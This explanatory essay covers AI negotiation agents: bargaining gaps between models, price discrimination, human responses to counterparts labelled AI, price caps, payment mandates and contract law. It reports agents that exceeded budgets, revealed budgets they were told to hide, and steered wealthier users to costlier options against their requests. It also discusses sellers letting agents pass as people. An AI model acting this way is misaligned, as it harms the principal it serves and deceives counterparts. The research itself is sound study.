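According to the paper, weak sellers "earned" up to 14% less, and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes this as a loss of profit. The figure compares the prices paid, so the loss of profit must be larger. If the phone cost the seller $800, a fall in price from $939 to $827 cuts the profit from $139 to $27. Over all its negotiations, GPT-4.1 made 13 times as much profit as GPT-3.5 from the same products. A weak agent could ruin a small supplier that sells to a large company, while a consumer buying a phone would lose perhaps $10 to $30.

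The agents also made errors, and the buyer's budget affected which ones. When budgets were below the retail price, some buyer agents exceeded them. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases overall and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 0.4% to 4.8% for the other seven models. Stanford HAI gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually costs $1,000, but whose agent agreed to pay $900. A person with little money is more likely to set such a budget and less able to cover the excess.

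When buyers had large budgets, several models paid more than the retail price, typically after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, although its prompt said not to do so unless necessary. Even agents that never overpaid bargained less as the budget grew. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Someone may therefore pay more simply because they gave an agent a generous limit or connected it to a bank account with a lot of money in it.

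Some negotiations reached round 30 with neither a deal nor a refusal. This happened most with weak buyers on low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, which kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum. At the two lowest budgets there was practically nothing to gain from a deal, so these agents mostly wasted time and should have walked away.

GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5 are now several generations old. TERMS-Bench showed that later models have largely stopped making the crudest errors when they bargain over a simple price, but their shares of the surplus still differed widely. The choice of provider also shifted the split in Liang and Xu's supply contracts, and Project Deal found a gap between two models released within months of each other. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that exploitative patterns persist among frontier models and linked them to cognitive biases that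 greater capability has not removed. A weak agent in 2026 is less likely to exceed its principal's budget than one from 2023, but it will probably still get worse terms from a stronger agent.

### Different prices for different buyers

An agent that bargains with each customer separately can charge them different prices, unlike a shop that posts one price for everyone. Bergemann and colleagues saw this price discrimination when o3 was the seller, with eager buyers paying more than stubborn ones.

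Suppose a dealer has plenty of bicycles that cost $60 each, and three buyers have limits of $66, $80 and $98. The best single price is $80, at which two of them buy and the dealer makes $40. A bargaining agent that brings each buyer somewhere near the limit might do this instead:

| Buyer's limit | One price for everyone | Separate bargains |
|---|---|---|
| $66 | no deal | pays $64 |
| $80 | pays $80 | pays $74 |
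| $98 | pays $80 | pays $88 |

The dealer now makes $46. One more person gets a bicycle, and the total surplus rises from $58 to $64. This is an improvement if we judge by who goes without a deal, but whether the split is better depends on who the third buyer is, since part of the dealer's extra profit comes from her alone.

Her reservation price depends only partly on her wealth, because it reflects how bad it would be for her to leave without a deal. Her own bicycle may have been stolen the night before she starts a delivery job, while the buyer with the $66 limit has a good salary and another bicycle at home. Under this kind of personalised pricing, people who have few alternatives or little time pay more. People with poor agents also pay more, because a buyer's agent that concedes quickly reveals its limit without the seller having to search for it.

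Many ordinary negotiations are between one person with few alternatives and an organisation with many. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents, covers 18 kinds of dispute or deal. The other side is an institution in 13 of them, including medical bills, rent renewals, deposit returns, insurance claims and salaries. A patient can't avoid a hospital bill by switching to another hospital, and a tenant has to pay to move out.

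Current agents aren't always good at exploiting what they know about the other side, however. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of the same model, Qwen3-235B, bargain over a car with ten terms, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of what mattered to the other side. Sellers used the list to please the buyer instead of working out what to charge for. On a scale where 0 is the walk-away point and 1 is the ideal contract, telling only the seller about the buyer's preferences lowered the seller's average score from 0.45 to 0.40 and raised the buyer's from 0.65 to 0.72. It also increased the share of negotiations that failed from 13% to 22%.

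In their reasoning, the agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly, so they had understood the information. But they then conceded on those priorities without asking for anything in return. Requiring an agent to write down, before each offer, what it would give and what it wanted back didn't fix this. *PrefBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in models selling to buyers with hidden preferences. The models reliably reached agreements but did not price for profit.

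Training for profit can remove this protection, as it did with Liu and colleagues' seller, which learned to find the buyer who would pay most.

 

Retailers also get information from outside the negotiation. *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a November 2026 column in The Business Times, notes that American retailers already use AI for "surveillance pricing", to find out which customers will leave at a given price.

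### People who would rather not haggle

Bargaining was unequal long before software agents. Some people enjoy it and practise it, while others pay the first price they are offered because they are shy, busy or afraid of being cheated. An agent could help the second group most. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Rewrites the Auto Buying Playbook From Lot to Bot* quotes the head of CarEdge, an American company that negotiates with car dealers for buyers, who says that people care less about getting the best price than about not being taken advantage of. He was selling that service, but car buyers do usually face a professional alone.

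Some experimental evidence suggests that delegation helps. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three. Depending on the game, they could ask an AI for advice, have it coach them, or let it act for them. The AI's proposals created more joint surplus than people's own. When people only received advice, they often changed or ignored it and traded much as they would have alone. Delegating avoided this and appeared to leave people individually better off, although the evidence for that is only suggestive.

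Project Deal offers some support too, since friendly instructions did no measurable harm. A person who hates confrontation could send a polite agent and lose nothing, at least among colleagues. Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for such a service.

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes how widely available agents could compare prices, flag deceptive ones and negotiate for their users. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) goes further, arguing that agents could reduce online platforms' power over their users. It leaves open whether unequal agents are worse than existing inequality, which seems right, because no study has followed the same group of people with and without agents in a real market. Imas and colleagues found that prompting did not narrow the differences between people, which is one reason to doubt that agents will make bargaining more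 equal.

The gains may also shrink as more people use agents. The Business Times columnist's agent, Meta's Muse, offered to phone his internet provider and ask for the team that tries to keep departing customers. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers who pay $60 a month, and the 100 who call to complain get $15 off. Its monthly revenue is $58,500. If agents call for 900 customers, including the original 100, the provider can keep the same revenue by raising its list price to $72. Customers with an agent then pay $57, and the 100 without one pay $72. The 800 new callers save $3 a month, while the 100 who had always called and the 100 who still don't each pay $12 more. Competition might prevent such an increase, but a provider with no local rival could probably impose it.

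### If everyone had a good agent

Access to these agents is currently unequal. Clubic reports that OpenAI reserves its personal agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra, for subscribers to two of its paid plans, and that Meta charges people who use Muse beyond a free allowance. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the research on the MIT negotiation contest, thinks such agents could help people who never had the time or money for a professional negotiator, but warns that they could widen differences in bargaining power if wealthier people get the best ones first.

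Giving everyone the same model would remove the kind of gap that Project Deal measured, but it would not make prices equal. Suppose two identical agents always split the surplus evenly, and a bicycle seller has a limit of $60. A buyer who could get a neighbour's bicycle for $70 pays $65. A buyer with no alternative and a limit of $80 pays $70, and the courier who would pay $98 pays $79. The courier pays $14 more than the buyer with the neighbour's offer, even though their agents are equally good.

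Cognizant's coded arbiter has the same property. In the company's example, a travel package has a catalogue price of $1,050 and the seller's floor is $910. A traveller with a ceiling of $1,000 pays $955. By the same formula, a traveller with a ceiling of $920 would pay $915, and one with a ceiling of $1,050 or more would pay $980. The agents' negotiating skill no longer affects the price, but the traveller's need still does, up to the limit set by the catalogue price.

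Suppose a tenant pays $1,400 a month, similar flats cost the same, and moving would cost $1,200. Over a one-year lease, it is worth paying up to $1,500 a month to stay. If the landlord has a waiting list and could get $1,400 from anybody, two equally good agents might settle at $1,450. The tenant then pays an extra $600 a year because moving is expensive. An agent could help more by finding a cheaper way to move, or a better flat, than by bargaining well, since either would improve the tenant's outside option.

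Identical models may not perform equally on both sides either. In Cosentino and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 0.65 as the buyer and 0.45 as the seller when neither side had any information about the other. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its preference in 63% to 91% of cases, and the seller didn't get a higher price in exchange. The final price was also far more closely tied to the first price either agent proposed than to how much each side cared about price. A negotiation between identical agents could therefore favour the side that the model plays better, or the side that opens with the more useful price.

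Firms would keep other advantages. *Agentic Inequality* points out that a dominant company can use its own data to build better agents, attract more customers with them and collect more data. A landlord with 5,000 flats would know how past tenants responded to every rent increase, which a tenant's agent would have to guess.

A person's own agent may also use their information in ways they don't want. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 models access to the profiles and email of 32 invented users and had them recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. The users made identical requests, such as a flight to a meeting in Chicago, and every agent chose from the same 200 options. Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, $198 for a flight and $284 a month for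 insurance, so a more capable model does not necessarily act more in its user's interest.

Some of this may be good service, since a rich traveller may prefer business class. But some agents did it even when the user had asked for the cheapest option. Hiding financial information nearly closed the gap for flights. Hiding other information did not, and when users' employment details were hidden from GPT-5.5, its gap for insurance grew from $122 to $171 a month. These agents recommended purchases but did not bargain, so the study can't show whether they would also concede more for a wealthy principal. The smaller discounts that Zhu and colleagues found at higher budgets suggest that they might. If so, the people who lose most to their own agents would be those who can best afford it, unlike the tenant and the courier.

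*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions two possible remedies, a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. A basic service would help with medical bills and deposits, which many people now don't negotiate at all. Matching agents by ability is less promising, because tenants can't choose a landlord based on how weak the landlord's agent is. In a market like Project Deal, matching would also leave people with weak agents fewer trading partners. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a fairer way for agents to allocate resources. Auctions suit goods that several people want, so they wouldn't help with a hospital bill, which only one person has to pay.

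## How people treat a counterpart that is software

A tenant's agent that writes to a landlord, or a patient's agent that disputes a hospital bill, will often be negotiating with a person, who can also refuse a deal. That person may offer software less than they would offer a human, or accept terms from it that they would reject from a human. Either tendency changes how often the agent's own refusals lose its principal a deal.

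### The same moves under a different label

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) analysed the choices of 2,234 people in the United States who bargained online in groups of three. Humans made every decision. The experiment varied only whether opponents saw a player labelled "Human" or "AI", and how the instructions explained the AI label.

Each group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points. Players proposed a division by choosing a cell on a grid, and a deal became final once at least two of them had stayed on the same cell for ten seconds. A player who hadn't joined by then got nothing. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of the round, and its value fell steadily to zero. The groups played ten rounds with the same partners and labels, and one randomly chosen round set each player's bonus. Players couldn't send messages and never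 saw their own label.

The table shows the results for groups that contained both labels. The opening offers are from players who faced one opponent of each kind.

| | To or by players labelled Human | To or by players labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which the player joined the agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings in those rounds | £0.996 | £0.873 |
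| Opening offer from a player labelled Human | 3.33 points | 2.39 points |
| Opening offer from a player labelled AI | 3.23 points | 2.58 points |

Players labelled AI earned about 18% less than players without the label. Being left out of agreements accounts for 29% of the gap, and getting worse terms within agreements accounts for the other 71%. Even when all three players accepted a deal, those labelled AI earned about £0.12 less. The gap was larger when only one player in the group had the AI label (£0.223) than when two did (£0.117), and there was little sign that it shrank over the ten rounds.

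Players labelled Human made opening offers 28% lower to an AI opponent than to a human one. If the bicycle buyer did the same, and would offer the seller $67 in person, which gives him $7 of the $20 surplus, she would offer his agent about $65. An agent instructed to accept at least $66 would turn her down, although she would have offered its owner enough. The comparison is loose, because a real buyer doesn't know how large the surplus is, while everyone in the experiment could see the 12 points.

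The label mostly moved money from one player to another. The three average payoffs add up to about £2.42 a round, whether everyone in the group was labelled Human or one was an AI. Players labelled Human averaged £0.805 in all-Human groups and £0.882 in groups with an AI. But they didn't clearly profit from their choice of partner. In two-player agreements, players who could have had either partner kept 5.37 points with an AI and 5.26 with a human, a difference that could be chance.

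Almost every round ended in some agreement, so the experiment shows very little about whether an AI label makes a deal between two parties fail. Two players who left out an AI still had a deal with each other, but if a bicycle buyer won't deal with the seller's agent, neither she nor the seller gets one.

### What the label can and can't explain

Godazgar and colleagues expected people to treat an AI better if it represented a person. They told about half of the groups that the group might include AI agents trained on human play, and the rest that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent. The gap was £0.160 with the first description and £0.148 with the second.

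The difference between these gaps is close to zero, but the description may still matter. The researchers had chosen in advance the smallest effect they would care about, which came to about £0.07 a round, and their results narrowly failed to rule out a reduction of that size. Describing the AI as a delegate could therefore remove almost half of the penalty, or it could have no effect.

Humans played every position under the same rules, and the labels had nothing to do with skill, so a difference in bargaining ability can't explain the gap. For the same reason, the 18% doesn't carry over to real agents. A real agent might open high enough to make up for low offers, or propose divisions that people like better. It might also accept the low offers readily, in which case its principal would lose more than 18%. The experiment also doesn't show why participants treated the AI label differently.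 They may have thought that an AI deserved less, or only that it would settle for less.

The labels were also hard to ignore. Participants had to identify their opponents' labels before they started, and the analysis excluded the few who couldn't do so at the end. Someone who reads "sent by an AI assistant" under a message about a bicycle may think about the label much less. But most participants seem to have believed the deception, since only 9% said afterwards that they had doubted that the AI players were AI systems.

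### Unfair offers from a computer

An older and much better-known experiment seems to show the opposite. In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey et al., 2003), 19 people responded to offers to split $10 while lying in a brain scanner. Each person got ten offers supposedly from ten different people and ten from a computer. The researchers had set the offers in advance, and both sets were identical: five offers of $5, one of $3, two of $2 and two of $1.

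Everyone accepted the even splits. People rejected the $1 and $2 offers significantly more often when they thought a human had made them. Unfair offers from humans also activated the anterior insula, a brain region associated with anger and disgust, more than the same offers from the computer did. The researchers concluded that people react more emotionally to unfair treatment by another person.

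This is consistent with the 18% penalty because the two experiments mainly measured different decisions. The scanner study measured what people will accept from a machine, while the clearest result of the group experiment concerns what they will offer it. A person who feels neither insulted by a machine nor obliged to it might accept $2 out of $10 from one and also offer it only $2. The bicycle seller's agent might therefore sell at $78 to a buyer who would have walked away if he had demanded that much in person, but if the same buyer made the first offer, she would offer the agent less than she would offer him.

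Newer experiments conflict with the 2003 result. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) cites two from 2025. Dvorak and colleagues found that people demanded a higher minimum when an LLM made the offer, and Borthakur and colleagues found that people rejected low offers more often when they came from an AI than from a human. The 2003 scanner study is a weak basis for predicting how a buyer will respond to an LLM that writes fluent messages on somebody's behalf. It had only 19 participants, each of whom saw four very low offers from the computer, and few people at the time would have thought a computer had intentions.

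### Is an agent entitled to refuse?

Niszczota and Antoniou studied what people consider appropriate, which may differ from what they do. Participants rated each possible decision from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", which the researchers coded from −1 to 1. Participants earned a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen decision matched the most common rating. This gave them a reason to report what people in general think rather than their own opinion.

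In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated how appropriate each way of dividing £10 was when the other side had no say. They rated an even split highest whether a person or a person's LLM chose it. But the LLM got lower ratings than a person for eight of the eleven possible splits, including every split that favoured the person it acted for. For keeping £6 and giving £4, its rating was 0.21 lower.

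The second experiment used the ultimatum game, with 1,505 people in the United States. Its results for refusals were:

- When an LLM refused a human's offer on someone's behalf, people judged the refusal about as appropriate as one by a human.
- When a human refused a low offer from an LLM, people judged this about as appropriate as refusing the same offer from a human.
- When a human refused more than half of the money, people judged this more appropriate if the offer came from an LLM. The differences were between 0.12 and 0.17.

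The first of these results matters most for an agent that can walk away. People don't seem to think that only humans have the right to refuse. They rated an LLM that turned down £2 or less slightly lower than a human who did the same, but the differences were not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

The result for generous offers is odd, because someone who refuses £8 out of £10 gives up a lot of money. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people disapprove when an LLM gives away what belongs to its principal. If so, a buyer who gets a surprisingly good price from an agent may wonder whether the owner intended it. The shift is small on a scale two points wide, and someone who believes that others would find a refusal appropriate might still accept the £8.

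These judgements are compatible with the 18% penalty, since people can accept that an agent may refuse and still offer it too little. They are harder to reconcile with the experiments on low offers, because ratings that don't differ between humans and LLMs give no reason to expect either the greater tolerance found in 2003 or the greater resistance found in 2025. Part of the explanation may be that people lose money when they refuse an offer but not when they judge a refusal proper.

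It may also matter who gets the machine's share. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Godazgar and colleagues cite this study and Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) as evidence that people may respond more favourably to an AI when they understand that a person benefits. Their own instructions mentioned delegation without stressing who would get the money, which might be why they found so little effect.

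### Walmart's suppliers

Evidence from real contracts comes mostly from Walmart, which has more than 100,000 suppliers and can't negotiate individually with all of them. About a fifth used to get a standard contract. In 2021, its international division ran a three-month pilot of a chatbot from Pactum, a negotiation software company, with suppliers of goods used in its Canadian stores, such as shopping carts. *Chatbot Negotiations*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, summarises the pilot. Walmart wanted better payment schedules and price discounts. In return, the chatbot could offer softer termination terms or a chance to sell more to Walmart.

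Of the 89 suppliers, 64% reached an agreement, after 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5%. It then extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa. By late 2022, the agreement rate was 68% and the average saving was 3%.

These agreement rates are well below the 95% or more that LLM agents reach with each other in most tests, but they don't show that the chatbot or the suppliers refused too often. Nobody has published how many of the 89 negotiations had room for a worthwhile deal. A supplier that already had a contract with Walmart could probably refuse and keep its existing terms, which may have been better than anything the chatbot could offer.

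In interviews after Walmart's pilot, 83% of the suppliers that had closed a deal spoke favourably of the experience. They particularly liked being able to negotiate at their own pace. This figure leaves out the suppliers that did not close a deal, which were the most likely to be unhappy. Walmart approached 89 suppliers, and 64% of them, or 57, closed a deal. Even if all 57 gave an interview, only 47 were satisfied, just over half of those approached.

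Other accounts give different numbers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports that 67% of suppliers found the system easy to use and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer, though neither figure measures overall satisfaction. It also reports that Walmart saved 7% to 10% on average. In Fortune (2021), Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand claimed a gain of 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability on each deal. These figures may cover different contracts and years, and a gain in profitability isn't necessarily a saving on price.

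Nearly all the figures on Pactum's negotiation chatbot come from parties with an interest in the result. A note in MIT Sloan Management Review shows that a Walmart vice president co-wrote the original study of the pilot. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* attributes the figure of a 3% saving to Pactum and repeats a Bloomberg report that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human. In *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous*, on its own website, Pactum reports 82% for a campaign about payment terms but doesn't give the number of suppliers who answered.

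Suppliers also had little to compare the chatbot with. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, most of the smaller ones were negotiating actively with Walmart for the first time. A supplier used to a fixed contract may well welcome a chatbot that makes concessions, but might have welcomed a human buyer even more. Suppliers might also hesitate to complain to such a large customer about its software. For these suppliers, the savings also show only the value of negotiating over not negotiating, not of software over a person.

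Gizmodo quotes Darren Carithers, a senior vice president at Walmart, comparing the company's chatbot to self-checkout, which some customers love while others want to see a person. A teaching case from the Thunderbird School of Global Management on Walmart and Maersk mentions difficulty maintaining relationships with suppliers. Duvo.ai, another firm that automates replies to suppliers, asks the retailer to step in when a supplier is angry or rejects too many offers, according to its chief executive in Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026).

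None of this shows whether suppliers treated the chatbot worse than they would have treated a person. The chatbot worked from scripts and trade-offs that Walmart's buyers had approved in advance, so a supplier who thought software deserved less had little room to act on that belief. To find out, Walmart would have to send the same proposals to similar suppliers, half from a named buyer and half from the chatbot, and compare the replies.

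### Telling the other side

A person who knows the counterpart is software can bargain differently. The bicycle buyer needn't worry about seeming rude or keeping anyone waiting. Walmart's suppliers valued being able to take their time in this way. The buyer can also give less weight to a message that sounds hurt or desperate, ask to speak to the seller about something the agent's instructions probably don't cover, or send an agent of her own. If the agent refuses her offer, it may be following a rule the seller wrote last week, so she needn't conclude that he isn't interested.

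A seller may earn less if he tells the buyer that his agent is software. If an AI label cut his gain by 18%, as it did in the group experiment, a gain of $10 would become $8.20. He therefore has a reason to let his agent pass for a person, especially when his competitors' agents do so too. In the experiment, players with the AI label averaged £0.768 when everyone in their group had it and £0.659 when only one player had it, compared with £0.805 for players in all-Human groups. A rule that every agent must identify itself would thus reduce each seller's gain less than disclosing alone would, although sellers who bargain in person would keep an advantage.

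Some platforms already set such rules by contract, apart from any legal duty to disclose. Exame's *US$ 5 trilhões em jogo* (2026) reports that Amazon's agreement with its sellers has required AI agents to identify themselves since March 2026. Walmart shows customers' shopping agents the same prices it shows people. That protects a principal from paying more because an agent did the shopping, but it only works where there is a posted price, because when two parties haggle, nobody can say what price a person would have got.

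Disclosing the use of an agent can sometimes help the principal. A buyer who believes that the agent can't go below its limit has less reason to keep pushing, which is Schelling's argument for sending a representative with no power to concede. But she can't tell whether the agent has a limit, or what it is, just from knowing that she is dealing with an agent. A seller who discloses only that he is using one may therefore get tougher offers, as responders with unobserved delegates did in Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment.

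A record of fair behavior might reduce the disadvantage of being software. Godazgar and colleagues cite earlier work in which people distinguished less between humans and AI when the AI behaved fairly. However, they found no clear improvement over ten rounds in their own study, and a person selling one bicycle to a stranger has no earlier rounds in which to earn trust. The seller could instead have the agent say whom it represents, such as a student who is leaving town and will get all of the money. The findings of Ozkes and colleagues give some reason to think that this would work better than a bare "AI" label, but it would also reveal the seller's deadline to the buyer.

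## Safeguards and legal responsibility

If a bicycle seller will accept no less than $60, his agent can fail him by selling for $55, or by turning down $64 from a buyer who then leaves. Ordinary code can block the $55 sale, but it can't bring back the buyer who offered $64. Similarly, the law has fairly clear rules for deals that an agent makes by mistake but very few for deals that it refuses by mistake.

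### Blocking bad deals

The simplest protection against an agent accepting a deal by mistake is a price limit enforced by code outside the language model. If the seller's minimum is $60 and the model tries to sell for $55, the code blocks the sale, however persuasive the buyer's messages are. Bergemann and colleagues relied on instructions instead, and GPT-4.1 still sometimes sold to o3 at a loss, in sales that a check in code would have blocked.

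Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for weaker models, which often accepted losing contracts. They left these checks out of their experiment to measure how the models bargain unaided, so they have no evidence on how well the checks work. A check on a single price is unlikely to fail, but a supply contract is harder to check. Suppose a buyer expects to sell 40 units on average at $60 each, and agrees to take 50 for $2,500. A check that only compared the unit price of $50 with the $60 resale price would approve this contract, although the buyer loses at least $100 on average. The code would have to calculate the expected profit from a sales forecast, which could be wrong.

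A limit in code can also cause mistaken refusals. Someone who gives $80 as the most they will pay may mean "about $80", but the code will still block a purchase at $80.50. When a limit is approximate, the code should ask the principal about offers outside it instead of blocking them.

Keeping binding offers separate from conversation can also keep the other side from treating a loose remark about price as an offer. Bergemann and colleagues separated the two mainly so that software could record every offer, acceptance and rejection without interpreting sentences. They didn't run the same negotiations without it, so its value as a safeguard is plausible but unmeasured. The separation also doesn't help when an agent uses the accept command on a bad price, as GPT-4.1 did.

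*Game Over* (Eidenmüller, 2024) describes a stricter control on Walmart's scripted chatbot, which let suppliers choose only from fixed options, such as 30, 60 or 90 days' notice of termination. The chatbot therefore couldn't make an unapproved deal, but it also couldn't accept a better arrangement that nobody at Walmart had thought of.

### Why a price cap can't stop a wrong refusal

The bicycle buyer in the earlier example has a limit of $80 and will need a $5 taxi if she has no bicycle by tomorrow morning. Her agent has no information about the taxi, so it values holding out for $66 at $7 and accepting $76 at $4, and it refuses the $76 offer. The taxi fare reduces the value of holding out to $2, so accepting would have been better for her.

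| Cap in the code | Is $76 allowed? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| $75 | no | has to refuse |
| $80 | yes | refuses |
| $100 | yes | refuses |

A cap allows the agent to accept a price but gives it no reason to do so. The opposite rule, automatically accepting any price up to $76, would secure the deal but cost a buyer who is in no hurry $3 on average, because she would lose her chance of paying $66.

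A better remedy is to tell the agent how much value a deal loses with delay. Some evidence suggests that LLMs use this information. When Liang and Xu removed all mention of discounting from the prompts, their agents bargained for longer. This shows that stating the loss affects the pace of bargaining, but not that it makes agents refuse fewer of the offers their principals would want to accept.

If ending up with no deal would cost the principal money, the principal's limit rises, and the cap in the code has to rise with it. For example, if having no bicycle would cost the buyer $5, a cap left at $80 would block a purchase at $83 that she should make.

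### Asking before walking away

The agent could also ask its principal, the buyer, before it refuses. She knows about the taxi, so she would tell the agent to accept $76, for a gain of $4 instead of $2. But the seller may sell to someone else while the agent waits for her answer, and then she has no bicycle and pays for the taxi. If the chance of that is 10%, she gains $3.10 on average by asking. If it is above about 22%, she does better by letting the agent refuse.

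Asking the buyer has much less downside when the agent is about to quit, because the deal is lost anyway unless she steps in. However, a rule that requires asking only before quitting misses many wrong refusals. An agent that rejects $76 and offers $66 hasn't quit, and if the seller leaves at that point, nobody asks the buyer. The rule should also cover rejected offers within her limit, at least when a lot of money is at stake.

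Many firms require approval before an agent accepts a deal, which guards against bad deals but also delays good ones. For example, if an agent negotiates a price of $66 for a bicycle and the buyer's limit is $80, the deal is worth $14 to the buyer. If one seller in ten leaves before the approval arrives, the delay costs the buyer an average of $1.40 per deal.

An approval step can also weaken the agent's position, as Schelling's argument about commitment implies. For example, a seller might accept $72 because he believes the buyer's agent will otherwise leave, and the buyer then gains $8. If he knows that the agent must consult her before leaving, he can hold out for $79, since she would rather gain $1 than nothing. Against such a seller, the approval step is worthwhile only if insisting on $72 without it would have failed more than seven times in eight. She can avoid most of this loss by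 keeping the step secret, although LLM agents have sometimes revealed what they were instructed to hide.

Reviewing refused offers later causes no delay and doesn't weaken the agent's position, but it can't recover the deals already lost. A firm that makes 10,000 purchases could have its staff review a random sample of 100 offers its agent refused. If they would have accepted 20, then about 20% of the refusals were mistaken, give or take eight percentage points. The reviewers should see only what the agent knew at the time, or they will count unlucky refusals as mistakes. Refusals are easy to record if the agent has separate commands for offers and rejections. A review does little for someone selling a single bicycle, because they have no later sale to apply its findings to.

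The tournament, TERMS-Bench and Project Deal had neither an approval step nor a review of this kind, so they can't show how many wrong refusals either would catch. Bergemann and colleagues suggest changes to training, including a penalty for breaking a limit and a stage that teaches agents to respect limits before they are rewarded for profit. A simulator with access to both sides' limits could also penalise an agent for missing a worthwhile deal, but too large a penalty would teach it to give in.

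### What payment mandates record

A shop that sells to an agent needs to know that the user authorised the purchase. Payment systems have begun to record this authority in mandates, digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, a user who is present sees the final purchase and signs for it. A user who will be away signs a list of conditions in advance, and the agent later signs for a particular purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the shop and the payment companies to check in ordinary code that the purchase meets the user's conditions. This puts the price limit outside both the model and the control of the agent's provider.

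The conditions can cover more than a spending cap. The options in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include a price range, a total budget, how often the agent may buy, whom it may pay, which cards it may use and when. The *Checkout Mandate* adds permitted shops and items, with quantities and acceptable substitutes. For example, the buyer could authorise the agent to buy one bicycle, of either of two models, from any of three shops, for at most $80 and before the end of the month.

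Wishes that are hard to put into numbers fit less well into AP2's standard conditions. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000, but none of the standard conditions describes distance from a stage. A shop that can't tell whether a purchase meets the user's wishes can return an error and bring the user back to approve the purchase.

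Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* similarly combines the cardholder's identity, instructions and purchase in one record, which all parties can use in a dispute. According to the project's own description, agent-intent's *Verifiable Intent*, machines can enforce its numerical limits, while descriptive fields only provide context. The limits cover what an agent may buy and how it may pay, according to a draft posted with the IETF, an internet standards body. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops login standards, began work on common standards that draw on both systems.

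None of AP2's conditions specifies when an agent should accept an offer. Developers can add new conditions, but the shop and payment companies check them only when the agent submits a purchase. An agent that refuses a $76 offer submits nothing for them to check. The receipts also omit offers that the agent turned down, since they cover only purchases that a shop accepted or rejected. They could help a buyer prove that her agent overspent, but not that it refused a good offer.

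AP2 also partly protects the buyer's price limit. The shop gets the conditions about items, while the price range goes to the companies that handle the payment. But one company can fill several roles, so a shop that processes its own payments might learn that she would have paid $80. By then it has agreed on a price for this bicycle, but it could use the information the next time she buys.

AP2 advises users to let a mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and the mandates in its examples last one hour. An hour is long enough for a checkout but too short for a negotiation in which the seller replies the next morning.

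### When an agent's acceptance binds its principal

The main American statute on automated contracts is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model text for state legislatures. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Under the version in West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and an agent can also form one with a person. Software counts as a tool of whoever uses it under the Act, so a seller whose agent accepts $55 has normally sold the bicycle for $55. Both sides must have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer this from their conduct.

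The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* has a special rule that protects people who make errors when dealing with someone else's agent. Suppose a buyer types $700 instead of $70 for a bicycle and the seller's agent gives her no chance to correct it. She can undo the purchase if she reports the error promptly and hasn't benefited from the bicycle. The rule doesn't help a seller whose own agent makes an error, so he has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

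In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators. Under Article 7, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result is unexpected. A private seller who uses a marketplace's agent is therefore probably responsible when the agent accepts a deal, even though the marketplace runs the software.

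Article 8 softens this rule, but countries can leave it out. It stops the other side from relying on an action if

- the party responsible for the action could not reasonably have expected it;
- the other side knew, or should have known, that this party didn't expect it.

If the seller's agent accepts $6 for the bicycle because it misplaced a decimal point, the buyer should realise something has gone wrong, and Article 8 would probably release the seller. If the agent accepts $55, the buyer has no way of knowing that the seller's limit was $60, and the sale stands. Public test results could also count against the seller, because if he knew that his model sometimes sold below its limit, he might reasonably have expected it to happen again.

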